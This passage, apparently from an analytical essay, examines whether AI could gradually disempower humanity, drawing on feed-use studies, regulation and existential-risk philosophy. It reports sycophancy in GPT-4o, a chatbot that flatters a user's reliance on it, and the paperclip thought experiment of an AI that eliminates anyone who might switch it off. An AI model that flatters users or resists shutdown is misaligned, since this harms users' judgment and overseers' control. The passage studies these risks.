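Critics of Kulveit and colleagues raise this objection to nearly every part of their argument. If AI does all the work, wages disappear, but the profits go to the owners, who are human unless the law lets AI systems own property. Governments can tax any income the systems do earn. The most powerful countries and AI companies have perhaps a few dozen leaders, who could reach an agreement more easily than millions of people could. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn the leaders before the leaders lost power, and the leaders would have a selfish reason to listen.

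On this view, everyone loses control only if AI fails to serve even its owners, which would be the misalignment problem researchers already worry about. If AI does serve them, the danger is oligarchy. Some critics add that people might gain control by handing decisions to AI that reliably acted in their interests, as a patient does by choosing a good surgeon. They also expect a slow process to leave time to fix problems.

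Duvenaud answered in his interview with Wiblin that ownership has not always protected the powerful. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and could see new industries growing, yet it mostly failed to share in the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. Human owners of a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's could be in a similar position, because they would not run or understand it and would depend on others to respect their property. He conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep collecting a small share forever.

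His examples show that a particular elite can lose power despite its wealth, but industrialists and parliaments took that power, so it stayed with humans. For humans to lose power altogether, AI systems or institutions run by AI would have to take it, and the examples do not show how that would happen if the systems still obeyed their owners.

Defenders of the thesis also reply that critics overestimate how freely leaders can act, even when machines obey them. A chief executive who refuses to automate may lose the company to a rival who agrees, and a prime minister has to work through a party, a civil service and financial markets. The most capable AI systems would probably serve the companies and ministries that built them, and perhaps no one person in those organisations could change their direction. Leaders could then see the danger clearly and still have no safe way to stop. This argument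 is stronger when competition is fiercer, since three companies can agree to slow down more easily than three hundred.

If the critics are right, premise 4 fails in its strictest form. A small ruling group could still notice problems and change course, though perhaps only for its own benefit. Most citizens would have lost their influence, but power would remain with people whom others could persuade, replace or outlive.

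Another objection is that active minorities have always done most of a society's steering. Suppose a town of 10,000 has 100 residents willing to serve on its nine-seat council. If absorption reduces that number to 70, the town can still fill every seat. It would lose its ability to act only if absorption reached nearly all the people who start things, and they may be the least susceptible to it.

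The passive majority still matters because it can vote councillors out or refuse to cooperate with them, and because future councillors come from it. If the town's teenagers became absorbed in their feeds, the present council would carry on, and a shortage of candidates would appear only as its members retired. Councillors also use the same chatbots as everyone else. If all nine ask a chatbot whether to close the library, their opinions may be less independent.

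## Whether people notice and push back

A society that is losing the ability to govern itself can still recover if enough people notice and act. Premise 5 is that they won't do so before recovery becomes impossible. People have resisted many technologies they thought were harming them, which is some reason to doubt this premise.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses that history to criticise two scenarios, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by Kasirzadeh, who describes many smaller harms adding up to a collapse. His main objection is that both scenarios include feedback that reinforces a change, as when a company's lobbying raises the profits that pay for it, but omit feedback that checks a change, as when a polluted river leads residents to campaign for a clean-up. As a result, he argues, society in these scenarios slides toward disaster with hardly any opposition.

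This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who compared what people have learned about spam and propaganda to antibodies. But Jedlička is right that they say little about revolt. He reads them as assuming that AI-equipped security forces would contain it.

### Resistance and attachment

People respond to what they believe a technology is doing, and their response can change what happens. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Expectations can also prevent the expected outcome, because if enough people come to believe that AI is taking over their decisions, they may organise to stop it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which responses to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives.

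Several of Jedlička's examples of mobilisation come from the Industrial Revolution. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He also expects opposition from people whose income depends on AI companies, whom he calls "AI-loyalists".

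The machine-breakers were defending their wages, and their direct impact was often short-lived. In the fading scenario, people have even less reason to protest. The payroll clerk in the imagined day still has her job and doesn't miss anything she has lost. But anger over jobs could protect her indirectly if it led to laws that slowed the use of AI in general.

Jedlička's psychological mechanisms can lead people either to resist algorithmic influence or to defend it. According to reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966, people who think a freedom they value is under threat become motivated to restore it. A teenager whose parents forbid her to see a friend may want to see him more. Someone who feels that her chatbot is steering her may likewise stop using it. But she has to notice the threat first, and a feed that shows her what she already enjoys doesn't seem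 to take any freedom away. A government ban on the feed obviously would, so reactance could lead people to defend the feed.

Attachment can make resistance less likely. Jedlička cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak but offered warmth and touch. The children turned to the robots for comfort while separated from their mothers. Robots that talk may inspire stronger bonds, and people who grow up with them may defend them as they would a relative. Others may rebel against an artificial carer, as teenagers often do against their parents.

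Differences between political systems could also prevent a uniform decline. Jedlička expects countries to take different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues warned of "global and permanent" disempowerment. The European Union regulates more strictly and has stronger welfare states, the Chinese Communist Party controls how companies deploy AI, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. Culture may matter too. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Heart & Soul*, the sociologist Aneesh Aneesh predicts that people will adapt worst where family ties have already weakened, because chatbots and feeds will fill the gap.

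If twenty societies each had an independent 90% chance of gradually losing human agency, the chance that all twenty would lose it would be about 12% (0.9²⁰). Even one society that kept its agency could show the others what they had lost. But the risks are not independent when societies use the same few chatbots and apps, and a government that controls the deployment of these systems can also silence people who object.

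Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely any of these responses are. He accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, noting that societies have often corrected themselves but have never had to do so against systems more intelligent than people.

### Why correction might come too late

People may resist fading less than they resisted looms because each step is attractive. The clerk stopped checking her sample after two years without finding a mistake, and a sensible colleague might have advised her to stop. No single step seems worth protesting, so people would have to object to the sum of many steps, which they never experience all at once.

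The process also affects the judgment people would need to object to it. If a woman asks her chatbot whether she relies on it too much, a flattering chatbot may agree because she seems to think so, and then offer to help her plan how to cut down, which would have her rely on it for that too.

People who see the problem clearly can still lose to competitors. A newspaper that refuses to personalise its front page may lose readers to one with a personalised page. A ministry that insists on human deliberation may spend weeks on a decision that a rival government makes in an afternoon. Competition can also favour less absorbing products, but only if customers want them.

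A simple calculation shows why it matters whether the loss weakens the response. Suppose a society loses 2 points of collective agency a year, on a scale of 100, and wins back a tenth of its total loss each year. The loss then levels off at 20 points, because a tenth of 20 is 2. Now suppose that its ability to recover shrinks as it loses agency. If L is the number of points lost, it wins back

0.1 × L × (1 − L/100)

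points a year. The loss still levels off, at about 28 points. But if a war or a financial crisis pushed it beyond about 72, the society would win back less than 2 points a year and the loss would keep growing. In this example, 72 is the point of no return, and nothing visible needs to happen when the society passes it. If the yearly pressure were 3 points instead of 2, the loss would never level off, because recovery never exceeds 2.5 points a year.

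Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, makes a similar assumption about governments that have handed much of their work to very capable AI. Software directs officials toward vivid crises, so analysts who study slow problems leave or move to emergency work. After this repeats enough times, nobody has the expertise to contest the software's recommendations. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Combining formal ways to contest decisions with guaranteed attention to slow problems delays this to 25 to 35 years but doesn't prevent it.

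These dates come from a simulation in which capacity decays by design, so they aren't evidence of how quickly a real ministry would lose its skills. Sahoo's remedies include protected budgets for prevention and a rule that some decisions require human deliberation even when it is slower. A government could adopt both while it still has the staff, which would be the kind of correction that premise 5 rules out.

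### Cutting down and quitting

Many people notice that they use feeds more than they would like. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, in which an app recorded their time on social media, YouTube and web browsers. More than half thought they used their phones too much. About 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, and roughly as many wanted no change.

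The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These participants cut 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still spent 12 minutes a day less on the apps than the control group, because using the apps less had weakened the habit.

Other participants could set daily limits that took effect the next day. Without being paid to, 89% set them, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. In Frankfurt's terms, they did not want to act on their desire to scroll.

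Allcott and colleagues combined these results with an economic model and attributed 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 for 13%. This is evidence that people can recognise some of their absorption and reduce it with help. But with perfect self-control, they would still have spent about 107 minutes a day on these apps without wanting to change that, and the fading scenario could develop entirely within that time.

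The participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps, so some people who need limits may not think to set them. The researchers had guided everyone in the group through choosing limits, whereas few people use the similar tools that most phones and platforms already have. Most of those tools also let users override a limit immediately.

Asking people to use social media less, without giving them much help, seems to achieve very little. *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes studies in which researchers told young adults to limit their use for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes a day. Of the 346 people in these groups who supplied later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes in even one week. In a further study, researchers allowed 60 minutes and sent daily reminders,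 but more than half the participants assigned to cut back missed the target on all 21 days. Neither approach improved well-being, though too few people complied for the studies to test the effect of a real reduction.

Volunteers who want to change do better. HealthDay's *One Week Less on Social Media Linked to Better Mental Health* (2025) reports that 295 young adults who agreed to cut back reduced their social media use from nearly two hours a day to about 30 minutes, and that their anxiety symptoms fell by 16%. But they had chosen to take part, received $150 for it, and had to keep it up for only a week.

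In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025), 467 people agreed to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and use a computer. Only 266 set up the blocking app, and 119 kept the block active for at least ten days. Georgetown University reports that Kushlev saw this as a hopeful sign because the researchers had asked for something very difficult.

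The group that started first cut its average screen time from 314 minutes a day to 161. Two weeks after the block ended, it had risen to 265, so about a third of the reduction remained. During the block, people spent more time socialising, exercising and being outdoors, and they felt more in control of themselves. Their sustained attention improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of ageing.

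In the study, 91% of participants improved on at least one of three outcomes, but 87.5% would be expected to do so by chance if each outcome were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. The comparison with people who had not yet started the block is better evidence, since that group did not improve while waiting.

Quitting a single platform frees less attention. Before the 2020 US election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, paid some users to give up one of the two platforms for six weeks and others to do so for one week. Over 35,000 people took part. Leaving Facebook for the longer period made people very slightly happier, by 0.06 standard deviations, and the effect of leaving Instagram was smaller and less certain. People spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and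 all the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other phone apps. A person can therefore successfully push back against one company and still be just as absorbed afterwards.

Using a smartphone less may be a better aim than giving it up completely. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which some people gave up their smartphones for a week and others used them for an hour less each day. Four months later, the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. Cutting an hour a day is easier to fit into ordinary life, so people may be more likely to continue it.

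### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users pushed OpenAI both toward and away from sycophancy in GPT-4o. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company released an update on 25 April 2025 that made the model endorse harmful ideas. It withdrew the update within about a week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its reliance on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

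The withdrawal was quick and changed a product that 500 million people used each week. But the flattery had been blatant. A slightly flattering chatbot gives users less to complain about and may keep them more satisfied in both the short and long term. Research from 2026 still finds sycophancy in leading models, so the withdrawal removed an extreme case but didn't end the tendency.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which was by then the milder version. This time users protested to get the model back. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), the company reversed its decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers. Some had become attached to the model, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as known for its people-pleasing style. Others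 wanted it for practical uses such as creative work.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although developers could still use it in their own software. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates its appeal, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying customers. The company also said the protests had shaped its later models, which had more personality and let users adjust their warmth. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the removal a "calculated breach of trust". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had begun building their own versions.

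In the second protest, users resisted on behalf of the AI system, as Jedlička's account of attachment predicts. The protest also gives companies a reason not to make a popular chatbot less agreeable. Yet the campaigners found each other, organised, wrote to the press and got a large company to change its plans, at least for a while. Attachment to a chatbot evidently doesn't prevent people from taking the initiative, though it may affect what they choose to fight for.

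### What governments have done

Governments have acted mainly to protect children. By May 2026, at least 37 American states had restricted phones in schools, and Allcott and colleagues cite several studies in which such restrictions improved pupils' well-being or academic results. These rules apply only during the school day.

Australia went further with a 2024 law that bars children under 16 from having accounts on major platforms. It took effect in December 2025, and in January 2026 officials said that companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The law shows that a government can make companies act quickly, but the account total doesn't measure how many children stopped using feeds, since a child can lie about her age on a new account, borrow a parent's account or move to a less regulated service.

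New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving users under 18 an algorithmic feed without a parent's consent. On X, switching the algorithm off did not undo its effects, so such a rule may help children most if they have never had an algorithmic feed.

The European Union has focused on platform design. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its endless scrolling and autoplay, breached the Digital Services Act. TikTok can respond to the finding, which does not by itself force the company to change anything.

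Thousands of people in the United States have sued social media companies over the design of their platforms. In the first case to reach trial, K.G.M. v. Meta, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026 and awarded $6 million. Neither company would redesign its products to avoid one such payment, but three thousand of them would total $18 billion. The verdict could therefore matter a great deal if other juries agree and the awards survive appeal.

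Laws on companion chatbots are newer. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is software and that they should take a break. New York has a similar law. The reminders may help a child who has lost track of time. They are less likely to protect anyone from flattery, because in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattery affected people just as much when they believed it came from an AI.

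These measures are evidence that institutions can respond. The response has also become faster. Australia passed its law eighteen years after Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, while California passed its law on companion chatbots less than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

Most of the measures, though, aim at children, crises or compulsive use. Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features, which users would reject if they could choose in advance, from features that are simply engaging. They recommend more research on the difference, because features that people enjoy and would choose again can make them better off. A law based on this distinction would respect adults' choices, but it would not affect an adult who wants everything her feed and chatbot give her.

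Parents have also found a small-scale way out of the trap that kept students on TikTok and Instagram, by acting together without a law. Over 145,000 American families have joined Wait Until 8th, pledging not to buy their child a smartphone until the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. A pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same grade and school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a smartphone.

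### Correction over generations

Even if most people never push back, those who resist absorption might outlast them. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested this in a 2006 essay on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of other civilizations in such a large and old galaxy. He proposed that technological civilizations become addicted to computer games, whereas some people think they destroy themselves in wars.

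He reasoned that evolution makes animals want things that used to lead to reproductive success, such as sweet food, attractive partners and the respect of others, rather than reproductive success itself. A technological species learns to produce these rewards without the results that once came with them, as pornography does for sex. Since simulated rewards are easier to supply than real ones, its members turn to entertainment and lose interest in having children or exploring space.

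Miller expected some families to reject the entertainment, have more children and pass on their self-control through genes and upbringing, until their descendants inherited the planet. He thought religious fundamentalists and opponents of consumerism already lived somewhat like this.

The two parts of his argument are in tension. If resisters usually inherit their planets, many civilizations should have survived the temptation by now, and the galaxy's silence remains puzzling. The silence makes sense if resisters rarely succeed, but then humanity has less reason to hope. Miller allowed that resisters might have inherited a few other planets, which fits the second possibility better.

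Whether such selection could work on Earth depends heavily on how many children stay in their parents' communities. Suppose 1% of people belong to communities that reject feeds and AI companions. Couples in these communities have three children on average, other couples have 1.5, and a generation lasts 30 years. Nobody joins from outside, and children who leave later have 1.5 children per couple, like other outsiders.

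| Share of children who leave | When resisters become a majority |
|---|---|
| None | After 7 generations, or about 210 years |
| 10% | After 9 generations, or about 270 years |
| 20% | After 13 generations, or about 390 years |
| One third | Never, since they level off at a third of the population |

Even in the fastest case, a population that averages 1.5 children per couple outside these communities would have shrunk by about 70% before the resisters became a majority. Selection would also have to keep up with changing technology. A family can pass on habits that protect its children from today's feeds, but a recommender system can adjust to its users within days, and a company can release a new product within a year.

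The resisters might not need a majority, since a small minority can fill a town council if the other residents vote for its members. People can also copy a way of life without being born into it, which is much faster than selection through births. Since 2022, young adults have cut their social media use more than older people have, far too quickly for differences in family size to explain. If a younger generation corrects the loss in time, it will probably do so by reacting against its parents' habits.

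Strictly speaking, even a recovery after four centuries would refute premise 5, because society would never have passed a point of no return. But the resisters would have to remain free to take over. Having more children would not be enough if automated companies or a small ruling group controlled the land and government by then.

Their success would not necessarily restore every kind of agency, either. The Old Order Amish are the closest existing example of the families Miller had in mind. They limit technology, have many children and keep most of them in the community, and their numbers double roughly every twenty years. They decide together which machines to accept, which gives them considerable collective agency. But Wall chose them as his example of a life that is not autonomous, and people who avoid feeds by following strict communal rules may be little more independent in their judgment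 than the feed users they replace.

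## Whether gradual fading differs in kind from catastrophe

Premise 6 ranks a permanent fading with extinction. A critic might answer that the two differ in kind, which could mean that they differ in how they come about, what state they leave humanity in, how much value is lost or how they can be prevented. Dying of lung cancer after forty years of smoking and dying in a car crash have different causes and call for different precautions, but the end state is the same. Fading and extinction could also be alike in some of these ways and different in others.

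### The end state

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, included more than extinction from the start. He defined an existential risk as one where the outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided such outcomes into four classes:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate.
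- **Crunches:** human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become "posthuman", which roughly means going far beyond present human abilities.
- **Shrieks:** a posthuman civilization arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilization arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything people value.

In Bostrom's classification of existential risks, gradual fading at roughly today's level of technology would be a "crunch", because a "whimper" can begin only after humanity has become posthuman. Bostrom also classed Huxley's *Brave New World* as a crunch, since its stable world government stops progress. He thought a crunch much less likely than a "bang", or sudden extinction, and advised against letting it dominate people's thinking.

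In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reorganised the classes of existential risk around technological maturity, the point at which a civilization's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. Humanity might go extinct before reaching maturity, stagnate below it forever, reach it in a badly and permanently flawed way, or reach it in good condition and be ruined later.

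Fading could fall into two of these classes. If technology stalled because people lost the drive to develop it, the result would be permanent stagnation. If machines carried technology to maturity while people became passive, the result would probably be a flawed realization, in which a civilization has immense abilities but uses them poorly. Calling a realization flawed requires a value judgement, so someone who sees nothing wrong with a contented, passive humanity could deny that the automated version is an existential catastrophe. They would still have to accept that the stalled version meets the definition, because permanent stagnation is a matter of fact. Bostrom adds, however, that meeting the definition doesn't guarantee that an outcome is bad.

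The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) explains this as getting locked into a bad set of futures: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilization survives in a form with little or no value. According to EA Forum's *Dystopia*, Ord classifies dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* depicts an enforced dystopia. The fading scenario would be a desired one, if it is a dystopia at all.

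Gradual fading can be an existential catastrophe even if people are comfortable. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord as saying that merely locking in the present state of civilization would be one, if humanity could otherwise have become far better. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the parents may have ruined the rest of her life.

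### How much value humanity would lose

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) thinks that defining existential catastrophe only in terms of premature extinction is too narrow, because other outcomes could be about as bad. She prefers to define it as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. She measures the loss against immediate, painless extinction, which would lose all of that value, and thinks either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable threshold for "a large fraction".

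Suppose humanity's future has an expected value of 100, extinction a value of 0, and a permanently faded future a value of 30. Fading would then lose 70% of the value, which counts as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss but not if it is a 90% loss. The figure of 30 is invented, and the right figure depends on how much a contented life without agency is worth.

The result also depends on how likely fading already seems. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a faded one 20. If fading has a 10% chance, the expected value is 92 (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20), and fading would destroy 78% of it. If fading has a 90% chance, the expected value is 28, and fading would destroy 29% of it. The same future would count as an existential catastrophe if it came as a surprise but not if everyone expected it. Greaves makes the general point that an almost certain outcome is close to being the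 status quo. A future in which people avoid fading is therefore a better baseline for judging how bad it would be than what they currently expect.

Bostrom also ranks risks by how many generations they affect and how severely. An existential risk has to affect almost all future generations and be "crushing", meaning that it causes death or permanently and drastically reduces quality of life. His lowest level of severity is "imperceptible". A permanent fading would affect enough generations, but it could be classed as either imperceptible or crushing, because the people living through it might notice almost nothing, while their lives might be drastically worse than they could have been.

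Lives lost are much easier to compare. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. The survivors of the first war could rebuild, whereas the second would end a history that might have lasted another billion years. If Earth could support a billion people throughout that time, extinction would prevent at least 10¹⁶ lives.

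In the fading scenario, most of the people whose births extinction would prevent could still be born. Fading can therefore lose nearly as much value as extinction only if their lives are much worse than they could have been, or if humanity dies out much sooner than it otherwise would.

### Whether fading would bring extinction closer

If humanity faces the same risk of extinction every year, its average remaining lifespan in years is 1 divided by that risk. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, it can expect another 10,000 years. A society that worked for generations to make itself safer might reduce the risk to 1 in a million and expect a million years. A faded society that never did this work would still expect only 10,000 years, which is 99% less. With these invented figures, fading would be almost as bad as immediate extinction, even if every life in the faded society were excellent.

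Safety requires people, or something acting for them, to stay alert to threats. Bostrom thought that humanity would have a good chance of diverting an asteroid with a nuclear-armed rocket if astronomers saw it in time. A society in which few people take initiative might stop paying for the telescopes. Bostrom also argues in the later paper that the longer a technological plateau lasts, the more likely it is to end, either in progress towards maturity or in a collapse and perhaps extinction.

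However, Bostrom also expects most existential risk in the foreseeable future to come from human activity, especially new technology. Fading could therefore lengthen humanity's future, since a passive population might start fewer wars and invent fewer weapons, and software might watch for asteroids more reliably than people do. Whether it would probably depends on whether technology stalls too. If it does, people may be safer from new weapons but remain exposed to old dangers. If machines keep developing powerful technology, the danger grows, and people no longer provide the safeguard of asking whether that technology is wise.

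### A loss without an event

Catastrophes are usually events, and Ord wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history" (quoted in Kasirzadeh 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*). Fading may have no such moment. It could, for example, happen in 200 steps, each of which removes 0.5% of the remaining expected value of the future. One step might be the year payroll clerks stop checking samples by hand, and another the year a region's last local newspaper closes. After all 200 steps, about 37% of the value remains (0.995²⁰⁰), so humanity has lost about 63% even though no single step was anything like a catastrophe.

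One solution is to count the whole process as a single event, as people already do with a pandemic, which consists of millions of infections over several years. Greaves discusses a definition that would suit this approach. It is based on whether humanity's real prospects worsened enough between two dates, and applying it doesn't require identifying what happened in between.

But the answer then depends on the period examined. In the example, the loss passes 50% after 139 steps and would pass 90% after 460. A historian who examined only 100 steps would find a loss of 39% and conclude that there had been no existential catastrophe. A long enough period could also count unrelated losses together, such as a century of fading followed by a nuclear war.

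Another solution is to date a slow disaster by its point of no return, as Ord does. Convergence Analysis shows that he wrote that climate change could become an existential catastrophe this century if people now made a much later disaster almost inevitable. His "decisive moment" therefore doesn't have to be dramatic or noticed. Greaves gives an example in which a dictatorship takes over the world using AI that makes its rule permanent. Only the inner circle knows the rule is permanent, and everyone else goes on hoping to overthrow it. She thinks the catastrophe happens at the takeover, not when other people later discover the truth.

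A fading society could pass its point of no return just as quietly. In the earlier calculation, where a society's ability to recover weakened as it lost agency, that point came after a loss of 72 points out of 100. But a real society is likely to have a less sharp threshold than a simple model. If the chance of recovery fell by one percentage point a year, it would take 90 years to go from 95% to 5%, and no single year would stand out. Historians could choose a cut-off, such as a 10% chance, but only for convenience. Recovery also wouldn't have to be impossible for the loss to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves would count a global dictatorship as one even if people had a 1% chance of overthrowing it.

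The third solution is to stop requiring an existential catastrophe to be an event. Bostrom's later classes already allow this, since humanity could stagnate permanently without any particular event. Convergence Analysis agrees that an existential catastrophe could be slow and go unrecognised, and suggests that the slow failure Christiano describes would qualify.

If a catastrophe doesn't have to be an event, though, almost any disappointing future might seem to count as one. Greaves points out that never settling another planet is a non-event. Someone could reasonably see settling space as an enormous gain without seeing the failure to do so as a catastrophe. Convergence Analysis limits the problem by counting only the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential. It puts smaller lasting losses in a separate category, though some of them may be very serious.

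The lack of a single catastrophic event does not seem to affect how bad gradual fading would be. A man who loses his savings at slot machines over ten years ends up as poor as one who is robbed. But to prevent fading, people need to know how long they have to act, so the point of no return matters even if they can only estimate it to within a few decades.

### Decisive and accumulative risks

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an AI system far more capable than people causes an abrupt, large-scale disaster. In a well-known thought experiment, a system told to make as many paperclips as possible takes control of the world's resources to do so and eliminates anyone who might switch it off. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse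 from which it cannot recover.

In her example of the accumulative path, set in 2040, fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Financial markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

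One objection is that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how far a shock can travel, but economies and daily life largely recovered, so it is weak evidence that a global collapse would be permanent.

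Both of her hypotheses end in a disaster that people could hardly miss. Forster's *The Machine Stops* also follows the accumulative pattern, since its people slowly lose their abilities before the Machine fails. Gradual fading that never ends in collapse is a third case.

| | Decisive | Accumulative | Fading without collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | One extremely capable AI system | Many AI systems and the harms they cause | Many AI systems, mostly doing what their users ask |
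| Course | Rapid loss of control | Growing fragility, with partial recoveries | Slow loss of agency |
| End | Extinction or irreversible decline | A trigger, then irreversible collapse | Society keeps running, but people no longer direct it |
| Warning signs | Perhaps none before the disaster | Cyberattacks, unemployment, unrest | Few that people would mind |

If a faded society depended on systems that nobody could repair, a serious breakdown could turn its comfortable decline into an accumulative catastrophe. Until then, the decline would be harder to stop than one on the accumulative path, because people would suffer less and so have less reason to object.

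### Destroyed and unused potential

Convergence Analysis distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. A pianist with crippling arthritis has lost the ability to play, while a healthy pianist who never plays still has it. People in the fading scenario might be more like the healthy pianist, since they are legally free, the libraries are still open, and nobody stops them from putting their phones away. If they could turn back whenever they chose, they might have lost nothing permanently, and their situation would not meet Ord's definition of existential catastrophe.

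Whether this is right depends on what "potential" means. It could mean the value of the best future still possible. Greaves rejects this definition because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Under that definition, even a dictatorship that was 99% certain to last until extinction would leave humanity's potential intact.

Potential could also mean how well the future would go if humanity followed the best course available to it. By that definition, a population that could give up its feeds tomorrow has lost no potential, however unlikely it is to do so. Greaves rejects this definition as well, because many of the futures people worry about are bad because nobody expects humanity to act well. She concludes that potential is most usefully defined as expected value, which accounts for what people will probably do. An opportunity that people will almost certainly never take therefore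 adds almost nothing to their potential.

Over a long enough time, however, an unlikely recovery can become probable. If each generation had a 1% chance of turning back, the chance that at least one would do so within 100 generations, or about 3,000 years, would be 63%. Within 1,000 generations it would exceed 99.99%. Bostrom considers a delay of even several million years "brief" compared with how long humanity's descendants could last, so on these assumptions fading would be a long delay rather than an existential catastrophe.

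Suppose instead that each generation's chance of recovery starts at 1% and then halves with every generation, as people lose skills and forget that anyone ever lived differently. The chance that humanity ever recovers is then under 2%, however long it survives. Whether the loss is permanent therefore depends more on whether the chance of recovery keeps falling than on how small it is at the start. Communities like the Amish, or old books that people could still read and take seriously, could stop it from falling to zero.

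*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes people's present influence from its permanent loss. On the paper's scale of agency, which runs from 0 to 1, a society might score only 0.2 today but have an excellent chance of recovery because it has kept the people and institutions needed to take decisions back. Another society might score 0.6 but be about to lose the last of those people and institutions.

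The paper therefore requires separate evidence that the loss is permanent. Someone who claims this has to explain why people would remain unable to restore their agency, and a low score or a failure to recover by a particular date isn't enough. The experiments on feeds and chatbots cannot supply that explanation. At best they measure changes in people's abilities and opinions over weeks or months, and none estimates whether a whole society could recover after generations.

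### Whether "existential" should mean extinction

There is a good case for using the word "existential" only for extinction. Extinction is easy to define and clearly permanent, and people who disagree about what makes life good can still agree on whether any humans are left. None of this is true of gradual fading. Using the same word for both could also make modest evidence seem more alarming than it is. For example, readers might take a study showing that chatbot users become slightly less persistent as evidence of a danger comparable to extinction.

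Greaves has some sympathy for the complaint that many of these outcomes aren't obviously about anything's existence. She replies that the wider idea would still need a definition, even under another name. People need some way to talk about permanent global tyranny, or about a climate so damaged that Earth can support far fewer people for the rest of human history. The narrow meaning doesn't avoid disputes about value either, since philosophers disagree about how bad premature extinction would be. Some think it might be good because of what humans do to other animals.

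A narrow meaning could also distort estimates of risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the probability of an existential outcome into a part that involves a civilization-scale catastrophe and a part that doesn't. For example, if such a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and a 30% chance of then leading to an existential outcome, the first part is 3%. If permanent disempowerment without such a catastrophe has a 2% chance, the total is 5%, and an analyst who looked only at catastrophes would miss two-fifths of the risk.

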